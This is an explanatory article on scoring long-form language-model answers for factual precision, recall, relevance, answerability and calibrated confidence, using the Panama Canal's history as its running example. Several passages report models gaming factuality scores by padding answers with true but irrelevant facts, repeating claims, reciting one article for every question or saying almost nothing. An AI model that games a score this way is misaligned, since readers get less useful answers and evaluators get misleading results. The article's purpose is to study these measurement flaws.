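# Evaluating long-form answers from language models: completeness, relevance, answerability and calibrated confidence

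## What can go wrong in a long answer, and what calibration means

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with one or more paragraphs. A long-form answer like this makes several separate claims, and each can be right or wrong regardless of the others. Grading one is harder than marking a quiz because the grader has to check the claims, look for what is missing and, where the model attaches a confidence to its statements, find out whether that confidence is reliable.

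Researchers have not fully agreed on which questions call for a long answer. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, reviewed six earlier definitions and found them inconsistent, so they wrote their own. They define a long-form question as one that expresses a single, well-defined need for information and takes several sentences of explanation to answer. This excludes requests for personal advice or creative writing, as well as questions that a single fact would answer. Even with this definition, their five annotators agreed only moderately on borderline cases.

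"How did the Panama Canal come to be built?" easily qualifies and will be the running example. A French effort led by Ferdinand de Lesseps, the developer of the Suez Canal, began work on a sea-level canal in 1881 and failed amid disease and money trouble. In June 1902 the US Senate voted for a canal through Panama, then part of Colombia. According to the U.S. State Department, Colombia's congress rejected the treaty that would have allowed the canal, President Theodore Roosevelt sent warships to support Panamanian independence, and Panama declared independence on November 3, 1903. The new republic signed its own canal treaty with the United States two weeks later. Linda Hall Library's *Panama Canal* also names William Gorgas, the army doctor who ran the sanitary work, and George Goethals, chief engineer from 1907 until the canal opened in August 1914.

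### Why comparing words does not work

A good answer could open with de Lesseps or with Roosevelt and run to a hundred words or five hundred, so two excellent answers might share hardly a phrase. A copy of a reference answer with "rejected" changed to "ratified" would match the reference almost perfectly but get the central event backwards.

ROUGE-L, a standard overlap score, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, compared it with human ratings of about 2,000 answers from seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The overall rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering, was 0.56 on factual questions with closed answers, 0.11 on ambiguous factual questions and −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. ROUGE-L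 also fell as answers got longer, so it penalises thorough answers as well as padded ones.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose the better answer in each pair and found that no existing automatic metric predicted the experts' choices. The researchers recommended judging qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of using a single overall score.

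Human preference has a similar weakness when used as an overall score. Jahan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict which of two answers people preferred, and completeness had a weight of 0.41, while factuality had a weight of 0.05. Part of that gap may come from noise in the automatic factuality score they used. Still, people choosing between two fluent answers probably don't check details such as dates, so a vote for one is weak evidence that it is true.

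### Four ways to fail

A false claim is the most familiar failure: "Colombia ratified the treaty."

An omission is harder to see. A history of the Panama Canal from de Lesseps to opening day can be true in every sentence but leave out Panama's break from Colombia, so the reader has no idea how the United States got the land. A missing fact counts as an omission only relative to a list of expected facts (those a complete answer should contain), and someone has to write that list.

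A claim can be true but irrelevant. For example, ships up to 366 metres long can use the canal today, but that has nothing to do with how people came to build it.

A long answer can go wrong because the question contains a false presupposition, an assumption built into its wording that is factually wrong. The question "Why did Colombia agree to let the United States build the Panama Canal?" assumes that Colombia agreed, but its congress did not. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a usable rule for grading replies to such questions. A reply passes if it corrects the assumption, rejects it or reframes the question. It fails if it carries on as though the assumption were true, for example by explaining Colombia's economic motives, even if it is well written.

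Expert readers find all four in practice. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had specialists mark the errors in two answers to each of 698 questions, mostly recent ones from Reddit. A person wrote one answer, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the other. One specialist marked as false the statement that uranium is fairly rare. Another faulted an explanation of copyright for leaving out most of what copyright covers. Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness. In technology and economics, about 40% of the questions rested on a misconception.

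### Splitting an answer into claims and checking them

Here is a short answer to the canal question: "A French attempt in the 1880s failed, and the United States took over the project. Colombia ratified a treaty granting it the land. George Goethals was chief engineer from 1907, and the canal opened in August 1914. Ships up to 366 metres long can pass through it today."

Most current methods follow a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed in *FACTSCORE* using biographies of 183 people. An annotator or a language model breaks the answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker then looks for evidence on each claim in a source chosen beforehand (Wikipedia, in their case) and labels the claim. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported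 and unsupported claims.

For the canal answer, the result looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Bears on the question |
|---|---|---|
| A French attempt in the 1880s failed | supports it | yes |
| The United States took over the project | supports it | yes |
| Colombia ratified a treaty granting the United States the land | contradicts it | yes |
| George Goethals was chief engineer from 1907 | supports it | yes |
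| The canal opened in August 1914 | supports it | yes |
| Ships up to 366 metres long can pass through the canal today | supports it | no |

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. In this example, it is five out of six, or 83%. Min and colleagues labeled irrelevant claims separately, and their published figures show that they kept those claims in the total but did not count them as supported. By that rule, the same answer scores four out of six, or 67%.

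Factual recall runs in the other direction: it starts from the expected facts and asks what share of them the answer covers. Say the list has eight entries: the French failure, the Senate vote, Colombia's rejection, Panama's independence, the treaty with Panama, the control of disease, the change from a sea-level design to locks, and the opening in 1914. The answer covers the first and the last, so its recall is 25%. The sentence about Colombia hurts it on both measures, since it is a false claim and also stands where a true expected fact should be. (How the formulas treat such cases, and how an answer can exploit them, is a subject of its own.)

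FACTSCORE measures precision but not recall. Min and colleagues themselves note that a model may therefore score higher if it writes less or declines to answer more often.

Whether a claim counts as supported depends on the evidence as well as the answer. A source can contradict a claim or just not mention it, and many methods give both cases the same label. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search engine Perplexity that had been marked "not supported". Of these, 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence, seven involved something Wikipedia didn't mention but should have if it were true, and three were annotation mistakes. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, and found that unsupported claims were the largest group for every model they tested.

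Their results also show how much precision can depend on the checking procedure. On biographies of the same 183 people, Min and colleagues' human annotators gave ChatGPT a precision of 58%, while Jafari and colleagues' automatic pipeline gave the newer GPT-4o-mini 13%. Differences in what evidence the pipeline retrieved and how strictly it assessed support seem a likelier explanation than the newer model being that much worse. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which source and checker were used.

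Splitting an answer into claims can remove context that a claim needs. In "Colombia ratified a treaty granting it the land", for example, "it" means the United States, but the sentence alone doesn't show that. The extraction method in *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the splitter the neighbouring sentences so that it can resolve such references. The method also drops advice and opinion, which nobody can verify. The extractor in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) flags sentences that stay ambiguous even in context.

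Evaluators also have to decide how small a claim should be. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is split into minimal claims, "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses the date and the exclusion that make it checkable. But a single wrong year would make the whole sentence count as entirely wrong if it were scored as one claim. *TriQua* therefore stores the core statement with its qualifiers attached and scores each part separately. On ChatGPT biographies, this brought scores closer to human ones than the method from *VERISCORE* did, but reduced the average error by only about 4 to 10%.

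Splitting an answer into claims seems to rarely distort it outright, at least with recent tools. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). One misstated the original answer, and 13 needed outside context to interpret. The splitter had also missed three claims. The sample was only 15 answers, but it suggests that choosing the evidence and judging whether it supports a claim are larger sources of uncertainty than splitting.

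### Two meanings of "answerable"

The word "answerability" turns up in two senses in this literature, and they have little to do with each other.

In one sense, answerability is a property of the question, meaning whether anyone can answer it as asked from the available evidence or knowledge. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built an influential test of this by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to a reading-comprehension dataset. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable, but the accompanying paragraph supported no answer. The right response is to abstain, either by saying "I don't know" or, under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), by pointing out a problem with the question. The question about Colombia's agreement is unanswerable in this sense, though a model can still say something useful by correcting it.

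In the other sense, answerability describes whether a reader could answer a given sub-question from a text. It can be used to measure coverage without matching facts one by one. In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) generate sub-questions from a human-written summary. A judge model, which is a language model used as a grader, then rates from 0 to 5 how well a text answers each one. Coverage is the share of sub-questions rated 3 or higher. On one of their two datasets, the human summaries reached 95% coverage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 27% without any passages and 65% when given passages chosen to cover the sub-questions.

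For the canal, the sub-questions might include "Why did the French attempt fail?" and "How did the United States obtain the land?" The short answer above gives no reason for the French failure, and its sentence about Colombia addresses the land question but is false. *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (2024) uses a judge prompt that checks only whether any part of the text can answer the sub-question, so that false sentence could well count as coverage. Coverage scored this way needs a separate check for truth.

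### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely its output is to be correct. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares three ways to get this number: reading the probability the model assigns to its answer, asking the model to state a number, and sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree. In long text, confidence can apply to a single token (a word or piece of a word), a claim or the whole answer.

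Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that of all the claims given 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the items into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (items in group ÷ all items) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

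The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence ranks correct items above incorrect ones, which is a different property from calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 1 means that every correct item ranks above every incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5.

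Suppose a model makes ten claims about the canal. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and three of those are right too. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the claims, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

AUROC compares each of the six correct claims with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct claim has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower confidence in six, and the other 12 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 24 = 0.5. This means the claims given 0.9 confidence are no more likely to be correct than those given 0.6.

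If all ten confidences are changed to 0.6, they match the accuracy, since six of the ten claims are right, and ECE falls to 0. AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong claim is tied. The confidences are perfectly calibrated, but they still don't help a reader tell which four claims to distrust.

Confidence can also rank claims well but be poorly calibrated. If the six correct claims had 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.95, AUROC would be a perfect 1, while ECE would be 0.37 with all ten in one group, or 0.39 with each confidence value in its own group. This dependence on grouping is a known nuisance, and papers group differently. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Given enough examples with known answers, one can learn to map 0.99 and 0.95 to better calibrated values. But as Grimbly notes, any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the order of the items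 unchanged, and therefore AUROC too, so such rescaling cannot fix a confidence that ranks badly.

Something close to the all-0.6 case happens in real training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for calibrated confidence. Training lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many of its answers were wrong. Training mostly changed how often the model stated each of a few common values, until its average confidence matched its accuracy. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

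Claims in long answers can be ranked across many answers together or only within the same answer, and the two methods can give different results. Unanswerable questions are a separate difficulty, because a signal that identifies answers likely to be wrong may not identify bad questions. In tests on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that ordinary confidence reflected whether an attempted answer was correct but not whether the question was answerable. A model could be well calibrated on every ordinary question about the canal and still answer with high confidence when a question wrongly assumes that Colombia said yes.

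## What scores built from counted claims reward

Once a checker has labelled every claim in an answer, a formula turns the labels into a score. The common formulas use only two counts from the answer, the number of supported claims (S) and the number of unsupported claims (N). Several of these formulas' faults come from the arithmetic and would remain even if the checker never made a mistake.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

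FACTSCORE, from 2023, is plain factual precision:

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it responds to, excluding refusals. Every claim has equal weight, so the year of Goethals's appointment counts as much as Colombia's rejection of the treaty. Min and colleagues list this as an assumption. They also assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions reasonably well, but a question that historians disagree on would not.

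In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search results, together with a score called F1@K that adds a kind of recall. Wei and colleagues considered an exhaustive list of expected facts impossible to write in most cases, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports, so they used a fixed target number, K:

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

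F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

The second formula is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If K is 10, an answer with seven supported claims has a recall of 0.7, and supported claims after the tenth don't increase recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

VeriScore, also from 2024, kept this formula but changed which claims go into it. In SAFE, a model decided whether each claim was relevant enough to check. VeriScore dropped this step because it was slow and costly and threw out claims that deserved checking. As a result, VeriScore does not test whether a claim is relevant to the question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the score, computing it with GPT-5.

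### Three answers to the canal question

A complete answer to the question of how the Panama Canal came to be built might need ten facts: the French failure, the Senate vote, Colombia's rejection of the treaty, Roosevelt's warships, Panama's independence, the treaty with Panama, the control of disease, the change from a sea-level design to locks, Goethals's work as chief engineer, and the opening in 1914. This example also sets K to 10, which favors F1@K because in practice K rarely matches the number of facts a question calls for.

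Answer A makes four claims, all true and all on the list: the French failure, the Senate vote, the treaty with Panama and the opening.

Answer B makes twelve claims, nine of them true. Eight of the true claims cover expected facts, and the ninth gives the maximum length of ships today. Two of the false claims, that Colombia ratified the treaty and that the engineers kept the sea-level design, contradict the two remaining expected facts. The third gives the wrong starting year for the French work.

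Answer C makes ten true claims, but only the French failure and the opening are on the list. The other eight describe the canal as it is now.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Unsupported claims (N) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **F1@10** | **0.57** | **0.82** | **1.00** |
| Share of expected facts covered | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
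| **F1 with coverage instead of recall at 10** | **0.57** | **0.77** | **0.33** |

A reader who cares most about accuracy might prefer A, and one who wants a complete answer might prefer B despite its errors. Probably no one would choose C, even though it has a perfect F1@10. Replacing recall at K with coverage of the expected facts puts C last.

### Precision rewards stopping early

A and C tie for first place on precision alone, and an answer consisting only of "The canal opened in August 1914" would tie with them. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision, so another claim can't improve an answer that already has a precision of 1.

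Models also tend to become less accurate as an answer goes on, which gives answers that stop early a further advantage. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, precision fell towards the end for all three systems. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes the lower precision of longer answers mainly to models running out of facts they can state accurately, and less to early mistakes causing later ones.

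A precision score doesn't measure how many claims an answer contains. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both had a FACTSCORE of around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 claims on average and Vicuna's 46. Vicuna therefore gave readers roughly 18 supported facts per biography, compared with about seven from Alpaca. It also gave them far more unsupported claims, so it isn't obvious which model a reader should prefer. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the abstention rate next to the score.

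Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods for improving factuality. After retraining with one of these, FAITH, the model gave answers of a few words at most and averaged 0.6 claims per biography. It had the highest precision of the six models compared, 0.37 against 0.35 for the original model. Its F1@K was only about 0.04, against 0.37 for the original, so adding recall at K does stop the score from rewarding near-silent answers.

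Even the precision of such a model depends on how evaluators score answers with no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. Leaving them out would have raised FAITH's precision from 0.10 to 0.78 on a set of general fact-seeking prompts.

Repetition is another way to get a high score without telling the reader much. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. Without such a filter, repetition also inflates F1@K, because each repeat adds to S. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore gave credit twice for the claim that the subject was a community leader.

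### F1@K rewards any true fact

As long as S is no larger than K, the formula for F1@K simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S ÷ (S + N + K)

For B this gives 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82, as in the table. The score depends only on whether the evidence supports each claim, so a fact about the size of modern ships counts as much as Colombia's rejection of the treaty.

The same formula can reward guessing. For an answer below the target, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Answer A scores 0.57, and a fifth claim would move it to 0.67 if supported and to 0.53 if not. Even a claim with a one-in-three chance of being supported therefore raises the expected score, though a careful writer would leave it out. Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and only precision affects the score.

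*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports padding of this kind in early training experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The paper also describes the extreme case of a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

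Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies written by each model version that answered at length. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one version said it had no information on him and explained what garden designers do. Supported claims made up more than 90% of that answer.

Using coverage in place of recall at K removes most, but not all, of the incentive to pad. Suppose B's writer added ten more true facts about the present-day canal. Precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.86 because errors would make up a smaller share of the claims. The coverage-based F1 would rise from 0.77 to 0.83, even though the answer would still cover the same eight expected facts.

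### The dispute over K

*VERISCORE* sets K for each type of prompt to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. With 16 models, K was 11 for prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations and 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts GPT-4 wrote to elicit detailed answers. K is therefore based on how much the models wrote, which may be only weakly related to how much a reader needed.

*VERISCORE* says that F1@K favours longer outputs, and that a model giving short answers is at a disadvantage if the other models are verbose. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about nine sentences per response and scored 43.5 out of 100, while the June 2023 version wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. The paper attributes the November version's lower score to the recall lost through shorter answers.

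Papers define K differently. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of all extracted claims per answer, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. Under the second definition, at least half of the answers used to set K automatically get full recall, because they have at least K supported claims.

Chen and colleagues reject K as a "semi-arbitrary constant". They argue that it does not reflect how many claims a question calls for, which seems right. They also argue that it can produce a recall above 1, but the published formula caps recall at 1. They report S itself instead and call it the level of detail.

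This removes K but keeps the larger problem, because S counts padding the same as expected facts. Their own results show this problem. Training a model to raise both precision and detail increased supported claims from 23.5 to 38.3 per answer and precision from 45.0% to 74.5%, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The researchers attributed this to general statements that were correct but less pertinent, and they added a reward for relevance.

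The case for K is mostly practical. An evaluator can say how many facts a user cares about even if nobody can list everything a good answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* describes Wei and colleagues' proposal this way. Someone who wants a brief answer could set K to 5. This is reasonable, but it implies that K should come from users rather than from a median of model outputs.

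A value for K is easier to justify when the claims an answer should include are known in advance. In one of its tasks, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* gives the model a list of claims to include, sets K to the length of the list and counts only claims from the list. Recall at K is then the share of listed claims that the answer includes. For open questions, Jafari and colleagues replace K with a set of expected facts drawn from retrieved documents.

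Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K taken from different pools of models. The untrained model scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29, but the order of the six versions didn't change. A ranking within one study may therefore hold even if K is poorly chosen, but scores from studies that use different values of K are not comparable.

Small changes in K can still affect a conclusion. Adding one more training run to the pool moved K from 20 to 23 for biographies and lowered every score by 0.01 to 0.02, which made the study's only substantive improvement statistically insignificant. The ranking of answers can also change if they differ more in length. Answer A beats answer B for any K up to 5, but loses to it from 6 upward.

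### Telling omissions from errors

A variant of B could leave out Colombia's decision and the choice between locks and a sea-level canal but still cover eight expected facts. It could also make three false claims, all of them wrong dates in the French part of the story. Every number in the table would be the same as for B.

B's reader would wrongly believe that Colombia agreed to the canal, while the variant's reader would have no information on the point and may think to ask. B needs corrections to what it says about Colombia and the locks, whereas the variant needs new material on both.

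When a formula combines precision and coverage into one number, readers can no longer tell what caused a low score. Even the separate figures aren't enough to identify the cause, as B and its variant show, because neither records which expected facts the false claims contradict.

Counting contradictions separately solves this problem. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers in multi-turn conversations, reports the share of an answer's statements that conflict with the reference and the share of expected facts that the answer contradicts. B contradicts 20% of the expected facts, and the variant contradicts none.

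Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, label each fact on a checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. B would have eight consistent facts and two contradicted, and the variant would have eight consistent and two missing. They also compute a precision within the checklist, consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted), which ignores missing facts and so is 0.8 for B and 1 for the variant.

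### Scoring relevance directly

An evaluator can also check whether each claim bears on the question and report the share that do. Relevance doesn't depend on truth, so the false claim "Colombia ratified the treaty" is still highly relevant. The annotators in Amatya and colleagues' study judged relevance as though every claim were true. On this measure, A scores 1, B scores 11 out of 12 (0.92), and C scores 0.2 if none of its facts about the modern canal help explain how people came to build it.

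*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a version of this score for questions that come with a photograph. The questions are from Reddit, and the test set has 1,000 examples. GPT-4.1 gives each sentence of an answer 1 if it is fully relevant, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if irrelevant, and the relevance score is the average. GPT-4.1 also uses this scale to rate how well the answer covers each expected fact, which gives a completeness score.

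GPT-4o, answering with retrieved texts and images, mostly kept to the subject but left out a great deal, scoring 85.4% on relevance and 42.5% on completeness. People also included irrelevant material in their answers. Annotators who reviewed facts extracted from the original Reddit replies found about 14% of them irrelevant to the question.

To test GPT-4.1 as the judge, Song and colleagues had people rate 600 answers. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.855 for relevance and 0.733 for completeness. On this dataset at least, the judge was better at identifying on-topic sentences than at identifying whether an answer covered a fact. Scoring by the sentence is rather coarse, though, since a sentence with one useful fact and three useless ones could get the same 0.5 as a sentence with equal numbers of each.

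A precision score can also credit only claims that are both supported and relevant. When Amatya and colleagues added this relevance requirement to VeriScore, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking prompts for the versions that answered at length.

The true amount of padding is probably smaller than that. Where two human annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, they agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The annotators agreed with each other on 84% of claims, so people also differ about what is relevant. For example, they could reasonably disagree about whether de Lesseps's earlier success at Suez belongs in an account of how the Panama Canal came to be built.

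A relevance score doesn't measure completeness. Answer A gets full marks for relevance even though it omits six of the ten expected facts, and a single sentence about the opening in 1914 would too.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

Most of the unsupported claims counted in N may not be errors. For *VERISCORE*, three annotators compared 320 claims with search results and judged 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive.

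VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. In this sample, only about one in 16 unsupported claims conflicted with the evidence. The researchers merged the two labels because contradictions were rare. Models also did worse when asked to choose among three labels.

Some inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one that mentioned a systematic review without identifying it. Others combined several facts, and the search results did not confirm every part or the connection between them. One was that winning a 1968 championship had solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won and that he had the reputation would not show that the win solidified it.

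Long-form questions often ask how one event led to another. A claim like "Colombia's rejection of the treaty led Roosevelt to support Panamanian independence" is harder to confirm from a search snippet than "The canal opened in August 1914." A score that counts every unconfirmed claim against the answer therefore probably favours names and dates over the explanations these questions ask for.

Unconfirmed claims can't all be treated as harmless, because sources often contain nothing that contradicts a made-up detail. Perplexity listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. Min and colleagues counted this as an error after finding that her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. A missing mention is much more informative when the source should cover the point than when the source is ten search snippets.

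Changing the source used to check claims can change the results more than changing the model does. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, and the untrained model's precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14. Two of the retrained versions scored below the untrained model when checked against web results but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

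The checker also makes mistakes with the evidence it has. In an audit of 300 claims, human annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. The unsupported count therefore tends to be too high, even as a count of claims that the evidence doesn't support.

For these reasons, one minus precision is not the rate of false statements, although researchers sometimes present it that way. Chen and colleagues report that their training cut the "hallucination rate" (the rate of made-up or false claims) by 23.1 percentage points, but this figure is the rise in average VeriScore precision from 45.0% to 68.1%. Part of that rise may reflect fewer false claims, and part could come from a shift towards claims that a web search easily confirms.

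## Benchmarks that list what a complete answer should contain

Scoring coverage instead of counting true claims moved answer C from first place to last. It also required a list of ten expected facts, and a benchmark with hundreds of questions needs a list for each one. Specialists can write the lists by hand, as doctors did for the medical benchmark HealthBench, but their time is expensive. Researchers also take the facts from search results, fixed sets of documents, other answers to the same question or human summaries, and usually have a language model extract most of them. The meaning of a low recall score depends a great deal on where the list came from.

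### Nuggets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored answers against lists long before chatbots, at the Text Retrieval Conference, its series of contests for search systems. In the 2003 question-answering contest, described in an overview by Ellen Voorhees, some questions asked for a definition or a description of a person. Assessors listed the separate facts, or "nuggets", relevant to each of these questions. They marked a nugget as vital if a good answer had to contain it and as okay if it was acceptable but not necessary. Only vital nuggets counted towards recall. For the canal question, Colombia's rejection of the treaty would be vital, and Goethals's job title would probably be okay.

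AutoNuggetizer, a 2025 framework, uses language models to score the recall of nuggets. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that it uses the same number of nuggets for every question. This fixed number reintroduces part of the problem with K.

### Expected facts from search results

Jafari and colleagues build a separate list for each question from search results, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google for other topics. A language model extracts short facts from the documents passage by passage, and a clustering step merges near-duplicates.

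Next, a judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). The pipeline rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. It keeps the most important facts, either up to a fixed number or above an importance cutoff. Finally, the judge labels each remaining fact as covered or not covered by the answer. An answer that only makes a fact plausible doesn't cover it.

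Plain recall counts every listed fact equally. The weighted version is:

importance-weighted recall = total importance of covered facts ÷ total importance of all listed facts

Suppose a list has two facts. Colombia's rejection of the treaty is rated 5 for both relevance and salience, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. Goethals's appointment in 1907 is rated 3 for relevance and 2 for salience, so its importance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An answer that mentions only Goethals's appointment has a plain recall of 50% but a weighted recall of 0.75 ÷ 2.75, or 27%. A fact rated 1 on both scales has zero weight.

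The main results use plain recall. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on the 183 biographies from FACTSCORE, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection in which a language model wrote instructions to match existing documents. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | LongForm: precision | LongForm: recall |
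|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.3 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

The paper's abstract says current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm. But on LongFact, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite all have higher recall than precision, Gemini by 16 points. The other three have higher precision, but by less than six points.

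Comparing the two numbers is risky because recall depends on the length of the list. The LongFact lists had 7.4 facts on average, compared with 11.4 for biographies and 10.2 for LongForm. Models also made 30 to 60 claims per LongFact answer, so they had many chances to match each listed fact. If the lists had contained 20 facts, the same answers would probably have had lower recall.

Making more claims improved recall only up to a point. Gemini made about 60 claims per LongFact answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but their recall differed by less than two points. GPT-4o-mini also had the highest precision of the six models.

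Jafari and colleagues cut the lists to the single most important fact or the top five and found that models covered these facts more reliably than the full set. This makes low recall somewhat less alarming, provided the judge's idea of importance is close to the reader's.

### What single-digit precision says about the evidence

Three of the six models have a precision below 10% on biographies. If these scores are accurate, more than nine in ten of their claims about a person lack support. Small models invent details about obscure people, but human annotators had found far higher precision for ChatGPT on the same 183 people.

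Llama 3.1 8B made about 36 claims per biography, while the pipeline listed 11 expected facts on average. If those 11 facts were most of what the retrieved passages contained, the passages could have supported only about a third of the claims, unless several claims restated the same fact. Such limited evidence would keep precision low for any model that writes long answers.

It can't be the whole explanation, because 8% is far below a third. Some of the passages may have covered other parts of the person's life, and the judge may have been strict. Outright errors also contributed, since contradicted claims were more common in biographies than in the other two sets.

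The instructions for extracting facts may also have lowered recall. The extractor was told to choose facts that give "new insights or something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements, so a list could include a minor award and leave out the person's profession. A recall of 5% on a list of 11 facts means that the average answer covered about half of one fact. This looks more like a mismatch between answers and lists than a measure of how much the models left out.

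Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy evidence can distort recall. One way to measure the distortion would be to score the opening section of each person's Wikipedia article as though a model had written it. If these openings also scored in the teens, the pipeline would be responsible for most of the gap.

### Expected facts from a fixed set of texts

Dejl and colleagues assume that the evaluator already has texts containing everything important, so there is no need to search for it. They score an answer by the share of relevant statements in those texts that it covers, and they compare three ways to find the statements it misses.

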